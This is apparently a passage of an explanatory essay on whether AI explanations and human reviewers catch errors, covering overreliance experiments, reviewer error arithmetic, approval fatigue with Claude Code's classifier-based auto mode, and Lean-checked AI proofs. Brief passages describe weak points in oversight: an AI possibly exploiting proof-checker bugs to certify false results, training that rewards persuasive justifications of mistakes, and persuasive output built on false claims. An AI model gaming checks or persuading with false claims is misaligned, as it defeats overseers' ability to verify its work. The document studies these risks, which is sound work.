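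In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way out was hard but following a coloured line was still fairly easy. Giving the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

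So overreliance isn't inevitable. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible error. If a credit model wrongly scores Amina as a bad risk, the explanation may contain no visible error.

### When a language model does the explaining

Language models usually give reasons unprompted, and the reasons are fluent whether or not the answer is correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a fictional assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. They had prepared the answers with real language models in 2024, and they varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

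| Shown with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People believed the wrong answers so readily because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore between rows. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

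Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent, so an explanation can expose an error if the error is visible in it.

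Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow a solution but mostly couldn't check it, and half the answers were wrong. Without an explanation, they accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. These figures were 74% and 58% with an argument for the answer, 75% and 54% with the model's full written reasoning, and 68% and 47% with arguments both for and against the answer.

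The paper concludes that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts persuade without informing, but its figures support a weaker claim. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. With 25 people per group, each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so many of the differences could be due to chance. More telling, participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards.

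Other small studies have had mixed results. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), by contrast, 20 volunteers became about 29% more accurate at a specialised assessment task when they saw a model's explanations. As Bansal's team pointed out, a gain like that may mean only that people followed a model that was usually right. To tell, we would need to know how the volunteers responded when the model was wrong.

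People may not learn which assistant deserves their trust unless they find out whether its answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an advisor, usually a language model. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the consistently right one 38%. The lack of feedback is a serious problem for decisions like Amina's, because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

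### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. A route through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can follow it and check that it reaches the exit, even if the AI found the exit in some other way. A list of the words that most influenced a verdict may be perfectly faithful and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the verdict is right.

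Fok and Weld measure success by *complementary performance*, meaning that a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Of the 29 experimental tasks they reviewed, five had explanations that let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the human-AI pairs achieved complementary performance. In the other 24, the pairs either did not achieve it or did just as well without the explanation. But Fok and Weld drew their theory partly from these studies, including those by Bansal's and Vasconcelos's teams, so later experiments are a fairer test.

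Kim's experiment mostly supports them. Links gave people a way to verify the answer and reduced overreliance. Averaged across the assistant's right and wrong answers, people who saw only sources were correct about 53% of the time, slightly better than the assistant's 50%, while people who saw only an explanation were correct about 48% of the time. The margin is small, and the researchers did not set out to test complementary performance.

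Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, also found that people want evidence they can check. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. They overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when they also had a written explanation. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the evidence that would expose a mistake.

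The theory's claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's answer is harder to defend. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can help without verifying anything, because it may correlate with whether the AI is right. A loan officer might notice that the model tends to be wrong when its explanations give great weight to how long applicants have held their jobs. She could then trust those scores less, even if she couldn't verify them. But she would need feedback to learn the pattern, and Jones's experiments show that people do badly without it. Palod's two-sided arguments may be another exception, since they seemed to help people who could not solve the problems themselves, but the study is too small to be conclusive.

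Fok and Weld's theory seems right as a rule of thumb, but it is awkward to apply to scores about people. No explanation can verify that Amina will default, because the default hasn't happened yet. The explanation is useful only because it directs a loan officer to facts the officer can verify, such as that she owes £5,000 and that the bank's rules count debt against her.

### Rudin's alternative

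Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks the search for better post-hoc explanations is a mistake. She argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should instead build models people can understand when a decision can seriously harm someone. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case more bluntly. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model and criticizes most people for not even trying to build an interpretable one.

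Amina's bank uses an interpretable model, and her loan refusal shows the appeal of such models. The two explanations of the refusal won't mislead anyone who has the formula. With it, she can calculate both, add a third, and see that neither of the first two is complete. With an opaque model, she would have only the explanation the bank chose to give her.

Fok and Weld reply that, in the studies they reviewed, interpretable models had no significant advantage over post-hoc explanations in how well people decided. Their theory predicts this, because knowing how a model weighs debt does not tell a loan officer whether this applicant will repay. But their objection concerns how well interpretable models help people make individual decisions. A regulator who can read that each £1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by two points can ask the bank to defend that rule, and the bank can't reply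 that nobody knows the rule. This makes it easier to hold the bank accountable, even if loan officers' decisions become no more accurate.

Rudin's proposal, however, mainly suits systems that score people using a manageable list of facts. It offers little for language models, because nobody can write a short formula that drafts legal advice or finds a mathematical proof. Even for scoring, developers have to test on their own data whether an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one. A public body that chose an opaque model without making that comparison would struggle to justify its choice.

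### Is a convincing rationale evidence?

A convincing argument should count as evidence for a result, but how much it should count depends on how often wrong results come with equally convincing arguments. In Palod's experiment, half of the answers were right. When people who had read the model's full reasoning judged an answer correct, it was correct 58% of the time. Their judgment was therefore only slight evidence that the answer was right, since picking answers at random would have given 50%.

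Language models can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. On average, AI systems shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed. It seems to have come from the amount of information the AI could supply. The AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

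Accuracy mattered little to how people responded. The total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

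These conversations differ from a typical explanation of an AI result because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, and because political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer. A model that explains a credit decision may have no such instruction, and a trained reviewer may be more careful than a paid survey participant. Still, given these experiments, we cannot assume that readers would notice if a fluent and detailed case rested on false claims.

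Training may make this worse. Zhu's team measured how well a justification helps a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to four situations, defined by whether the answer was right and whether the rater would have judged it correctly without the justification. Chance performance scores 0.5. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and in one small model this step lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.60 for wrong answers that raters had already failed to catch. It is plausible that a model trained to give answers people like also learns to justify its mistakes in ways people like. More accurate models also tended to score worse overall. Most of the raters were language models, which agreed only moderately with the human students, so these results need to be confirmed with people.

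Raters benefited from added outside information, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or the results of a fact-check, but not from justifications reworded in a different style. An official who has to approve a model's answer should therefore ask for information that can't come from the model's own argument.

### Faults to fix and facts to dispute

Explanations are better at showing how a model behaves in general. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people studied an AI's decisions and explanations, then tried to describe the rule it used to sort items into two classes. Fourteen people identified the rule when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 when they were 85% correct, 4 at 70% and 2 at 55%. So people can learn how a model works from explanations that are mostly right, and a developer can use that knowledge to find faults.

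Suppose that attributions for thousands of loan decisions repeatedly identify the applicant's postcode as an important factor. The developer can change the postcodes and run the model again to see whether the scores change. If they do, she can remove the input or retrain the model. She doesn't have to trust any single attribution, because she uses them only to decide what to test. An official who has ten minutes to review one file can't run these tests.

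Affected people can also use an explanation that gives them little evidence about whether the model was right. The counterfactual gives Amina a target and a fact to dispute. If she actually owes £1,500 and the bank's records are out of date, she knows which figure to challenge. If the explanation were instead that she is new in her job, she could only wait. A later section covers what the law entitles her to.

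A counterfactual is useful to Amina only if she can act on it and the bank honours it. She cannot act on advice to be ten years older, and a target of £1,500 is of little use if the bank changes its formula while she is saving. A counterfactual also does not justify the refusal, so Amina can still ask why the bank treats £1,000 of debt as seriously as £2,000 of missing income.

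## Can a human reviewer catch an AI system's errors?

Many organisations defend their use of AI by pointing out that a person checks the results. This *reviewer* can accept, change or reject what the AI produced. The check protects people only if the reviewer reverses wrong results and leaves right ones alone. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors but miss many others and add some of their own. Sometimes a person and an AI together do worse than either would alone.

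### A failing AI for heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system had stopped working. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw them as graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal. They had advice from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy.

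The researchers had in fact set the advice themselves. It was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. The graphs for the last ten also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last. Bad advice seems to have caused the decline, because the sounds did not get harder. Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the advice, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start. Anyone who had realised how bad the advice was could have got the last ten sounds right by always choosing the opposite answer.

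When asked about the experiment afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered before seeing the advice also lost confidence in their own first answers, and did so sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI, as they should have. This would be a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking other evidence.

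The experiment was artificial in ways that could have made the task harder or easier than real work. Participants knew only each patient's age group and sex, whereas a doctor normally sees the patient and knows more. But they also worked in a quiet room, could replay each sound as often as they liked, and had no other patients waiting. Real systems may also fail more gradually or erratically than the one in the experiment. Because the advice got worse just as the graphs stopped matching, it is unclear which change mattered more in the last block.

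### Judging before seeing the answer

Some participants had to classify each sound before seeing the advice. This tested a remedy called *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. People who have already reached a view should be less likely to adopt the AI's view by default, and disagreeing with the AI should prompt them to look again.

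An earlier experiment gave this idea some support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

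When the AI was wrong, people named the right ingredient in 27% of answers under the forcing designs, compared with 8% when they saw the suggestion straight away. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Across all questions, forcing made no real difference (57% against 56%), which implies that people also rejected a little more good advice. People tended to do best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least, and forcing mostly helped those who enjoy demanding thinking.

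In the heart-sound experiment, forcing participants to judge before seeing the advice did not help overall. In the last block, final accuracy was 52% for participants who judged first and 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and only ten sounds, this is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but forcing clearly did not stop people from abandoning correct answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another case in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

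The difference may lie in how easily people could check the advice. In the meal experiment, the AI missed an ingredient that was visible in the photograph. A heart murmur can be faint, and a doctor who hears none when the AI reports one can't easily tell which of them is mistaken. Neither experiment tested this possibility, but it fits the earlier finding that explanations help most when they give people something to verify.

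### What would count as success?

Schlicker and colleagues describe two possible standards for successful oversight. Reviewed results could be better than the AI's results alone, or at least no worse than what people would achieve without the AI. In the first block of heart sounds, the AI's advice was 90% accurate and the assisted participants were 81% accurate, so they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, as the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people.

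The right standard for judging human review depends on the alternative. If a hospital would otherwise let the AI run unattended, it should ask whether reviewers improve on the AI's results. If its doctors worked without AI until last year, it should also ask whether patients are now worse off.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

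Much depended on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

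The bird task shows that review can work very well. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That would be a problem for policies that rely on human oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it outperforms their staff.

Experience also helps in medicine, but it only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gave primary care doctors and medical students made-up AI advice about ear infections. On an index where values above 1 mean the AI was misleading people into wrong diagnoses, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion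 was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro's team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work, so the exact figures may shift.

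*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is plausible for reviewers. For example, an employee can contribute more by checking whether a bank account belongs to the claimant, which is information the model may have lacked, than by estimating the probability of fraud, which is what the model does best.

### Discriminatory advice

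The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to catch inaccurate results and to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that involved repaying borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

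Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its AI as much as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

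Participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. By overriding it, they lost much of the benefit of its predictions, and its bias still affected whom they chose.

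In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes. Monitoring a thousand choices between a man and a woman can reveal a pattern of bias against women even when each choice looks reasonable on its own.

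### When a careful reviewer adds errors

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them and reverses 15 of the wrong decisions, but also 29 of the 950 right ones. That leaves 35 of the AI's errors and adds 29 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 64.

This reviewer clearly has some ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, since she reverses 30% of the wrong ones and only 3% of the right ones. But 950 of the 1,000 decisions are right and only 50 are wrong, so she reverses about 29 right decisions and 15 wrong ones.

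The general rule follows from the same count. Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of right decisions that she reverses. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if the errors she removes outnumber those she adds, which means *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, review reduces errors only if:

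*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The reviewer in this example is about 10 times as likely, so she adds errors. If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, the ratio would only have to exceed 4, and she would cut the errors in 1,000 decisions from 200 to about 164. At an error rate of 1%, it would have to exceed 99. She breaks even when the AI is wrong about 9% of the time. A reviewer who is useful today can therefore become harmful after the developer improves the model, even if she works exactly as before.

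The first block of heart sounds fits this pattern. The advice was wrong 10% of the time, but participants who received it were wrong 19% of the time, so they must have rejected good advice more often than bad.

Some errors do more harm than others. In the example, review would still reduce the total harm if the errors the reviewer caught were about twice as damaging as the ones she added. That could easily be true if the errors she caught would have left families without benefits for months, while her own delayed a payment by a day.

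An organisation can also choose which decisions to send her. Suppose it can pick out 100 decisions that contain 30 of the 50 errors, perhaps because the AI was least confident about them. If she reverses wrong and right decisions at the same rates as before, she corrects 9 errors and adds 2, so the total falls from 50 to 43. Assuming the same rates is somewhat optimistic, since cases that confuse the AI may also confuse her, but she would review a tenth as many decisions and have ten times as long to spend on each.

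A manager who sees only how often the reviewer overrules the AI would miss all of this. In the example, the reviewer overrules it 44 times in 1,000, which looks diligent. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Having people judge before they see the AI result helps with this count, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

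### Planting known errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows which decisions are wrong, so *c* and *f* are unknown. One way to measure them is to plant cases with known answers in the reviewer's normal workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls such planted errors "canaries" and cites research on airport baggage screening, where the same method measures how well staff spot threats on X-ray images.

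A benefits office could take 40 old claims whose correct outcomes it has established, attach a wrong AI result to each, and mix them in with new claims. It would have to intercept the planted cases before anyone acted on them. If the reviewer reverses 12 of the 40, the best estimate of *c* is 30%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 18% and 45%.

The office also needs cases in which the AI's result is known to be right. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It needs many of these cases because small differences in *f* matter. In the example, review adds errors when *f* is 3% and would reduce them if *f* were below about 1.6%. A hundred known-right cases are too few to distinguish those two rates reliably.

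The test's accuracy depends on which errors are planted. Obvious errors make reviewers look better than they are, and people who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual. Some errors can't be planted because there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for hiring, where it is unclear whether a reviewer should be bound by the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge their performance. They suggest using missed errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

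### Approving by habit

AI agents strain reviewers in a different way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

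A 97% approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that in one such test, run by Anthropic, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse as sessions went on.

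Anthropic cited its test results when it made the classifier, instead of the user, review such requests by default on most of its subscription plans. It benefits commercially from this change because uninterrupted agents get more work done. By the reasoning above, we should also compare how often people and the classifier block harmless commands. Anthropic says the automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Even if we discount the results somewhat because of Anthropic's commercial interest, a person who catches one dangerous command in twenty is a weak safeguard.

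People seem to review more actively when they get fewer and bigger questions. Hyrax notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Some of that difference may arise because plans are unwanted more often than single commands. Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Cosmic, a software company, summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. These figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

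Mitchell and colleagues argue that watching an agent is very demanding. It can produce plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to keep track of all this while pursuing the goal they started the agent for. They also worry that if developers train models on users' approvals, training could reward output that is confident and easy to skim, because that is what tired people approve. This is plausible, but they do not show it happening.

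Volume and time pressure affect reviewers of ordinary decisions too. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, cites research in which poor machine-learning recommendations influenced clinicians' treatment decisions, especially when the clinicians were under heavy mental load. An employee with 200 files to review in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Her manager set that workload, and any inquiry into whether she could really review the files should start with it.

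### Losing the skill to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) similarly argues that if AI handles the routine cases, doctors are left with the hardest ones and lose the everyday practice that built their judgement.

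The reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence is still limited. Mitchell's team cites, among other work, an observational study of endoscopists who had become used to AI assistance and a small body of research on critical thinking among language model users. Such studies can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes. It is also too early to know how much skill a reviewer loses over ten years.

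Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They would also remove targets that reward quick approval and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing. Citing the meal experiment, they also recommend that reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, though the heart-sound results make it doubtful that this will catch more errors. Schlicker's team thinks it may still help preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes extra time.

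The error arithmetic partly supports people who expect the problem to fade as AI improves, because the better the AI, the more likely it is that case-by-case review makes things worse. But an AI that has been excellent for months can still break down, and then somebody has to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice than a doctor under time pressure, because they can monitor results across many patients. A sudden rise in the share of abnormal heart sounds is fairly obvious in ten thousand results, but someone who has heard only ten can't detect it.

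Regular unaided work would also show how well staff perform without the AI. An organisation needs this baseline to judge whether its AI-assisted reviewers do at least as well as unaided people. It should take the first measurement before it introduces the system. After years of relying on the AI, staff may perform worse without it, and the assisted results would then look good only against a lower baseline.

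## Can a result be accepted if it is reliable but unexplained?

A hospital that monitors ten thousand heart-sound results can notice that its AI system has broken down without knowing how the system classified any of them. People can often check other AI results in the same way, by testing the output without tracing the model's reasoning. Such tests can be nearly conclusive for a mathematical proof, but they are weaker for software and weaker still for a series of decisions about people. Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. Even where the tests are good, philosophers disagree about whether a record of accuracy is enough to justify refusing somebody something.

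### Checking a proof by machine

3SUM is a standard computer science problem of deciding whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and for decades most researchers believed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about *n* to the power of 1.9992. On a list of a million numbers that is only about 1% fewer steps, and the estimate leaves out a constant so large that the method may be useless in practice. But researchers had relied on the old belief to argue that many other problems were hard too, and much of that argument no longer holds.

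An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of the company's model Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed this algorithm instead, producing 16 million tokens without human input. Nobody has to read those tokens to find out whether the algorithm works, because Claude later proved the main results in Lean.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The author, human or machine, writes the theorem as a formal statement and then gives a proof in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they thought of it, so it works the same way when the author is a model whose reasoning cannot be traced.

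A proof checker guards against a common weakness of language models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible filler, and have no reputation to lose if they are wrong. He doubted that AI could yet write a long and delicate proof. Models have done so many times since, but the weakness he described is still a good reason to use a checker, because a tired reader may miss a gap that the checker's kernel would reject.

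Some of these proofs are far too long for anyone to read. In November, Anthropic models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out that the checker can also have faults. Past bugs in the kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such faults to "prove" something false. He wants them fixed urgently, but he saw no sign that an AI was exploiting them. He noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had been. Mathematicians can reduce the remaining risk by running a proof through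 a second checker that other programmers wrote independently.

### The right theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what people meant. Suppose somebody formalises 3SUM and forgets to require that the three numbers come from different places in the list. Then every list containing a 0 counts as a "yes", because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The kernel could accept a proof about this altered problem that has no bearing on 3SUM. A claim about speed also needs a formal definition of a computer and of a single step. If the definition allowed an enormous calculation to count as one step, almost any algorithm would look fast.

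So somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. These are usually a tiny fraction of the whole text, but the reader has to know both the subject and Lean, and has to notice which claims the certificate covers. The certificate for Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper covers the main results on 3SUM and two related problems, and one of the consequences, but not the versions for real numbers. When OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve a basic logic problem, its Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than the paper, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists.

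In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) has little patience with people who call a proof fallacious because of differences like these. He notes that Lean certifies a proof well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He's right that a small mismatch doesn't refute a proof, but it does mean that anyone who relies on the result should find out which of the two claims the kernel checked.

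### Learning from a proof nobody understands

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but when Aaronson (2026) wrote about the release the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, people appeared to understand almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's own model what one central component did, and it pieced together a clear statement from claims scattered throughout the paper.

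According to one definition in Fortune's article, people understand a result when it fits in their brain so well that they could regenerate it from the idea. A certificate does not provide that understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." What happened to the 3SUM result suggests that understanding has practical value, even if Thurston's remark can sound like professional pride.

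Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified and strengthened it, and replaced part of Claude's argument with reductions that specialists already knew. They also worked out why it succeeded. They had tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities and failed, but Claude used an identity from 1981 with a particular pattern of overlaps that saves work. They left out some slightly faster versions that were much more complicated. They state that Claude discovered the algorithm, and they take full responsibility for the paper.

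Karingula and Lovett (2026) simplified the proof further in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. They used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications and accepted a smaller speedup in exchange for a shorter argument. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the explanation of the central step from about 18 pages to 7. It then presents a different solution to 3SUM that takes about 5 pages in total and uses much more elementary tools. This solution also led to faster methods for finding 5, 7 or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to find.

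Chan's team also came across an AI-generated, Lean-verified solution on a website. It appeared to use the same basic idea as theirs, and it had no human-written explanation. The Lean check was enough to show that the solution was correct, but people who wanted to build on the idea needed a version they could follow.

A similar effort followed the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. The Computational Complexity post accepts the result, although its author had not verified the proof, and recommends starting with a simpler version by another theorist. OpenAI enlisted three specialists to verify and study the proof, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Anthropic also proved the result, and the repository for its *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and adds "Human understanding: some parts". Big O Speedrun, a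 website that tracks the fastest known algorithms, has separate marks for results that are claimed, verified by people, or verified in Lean. Such labels let readers rely on a result without assuming that somebody understands it.

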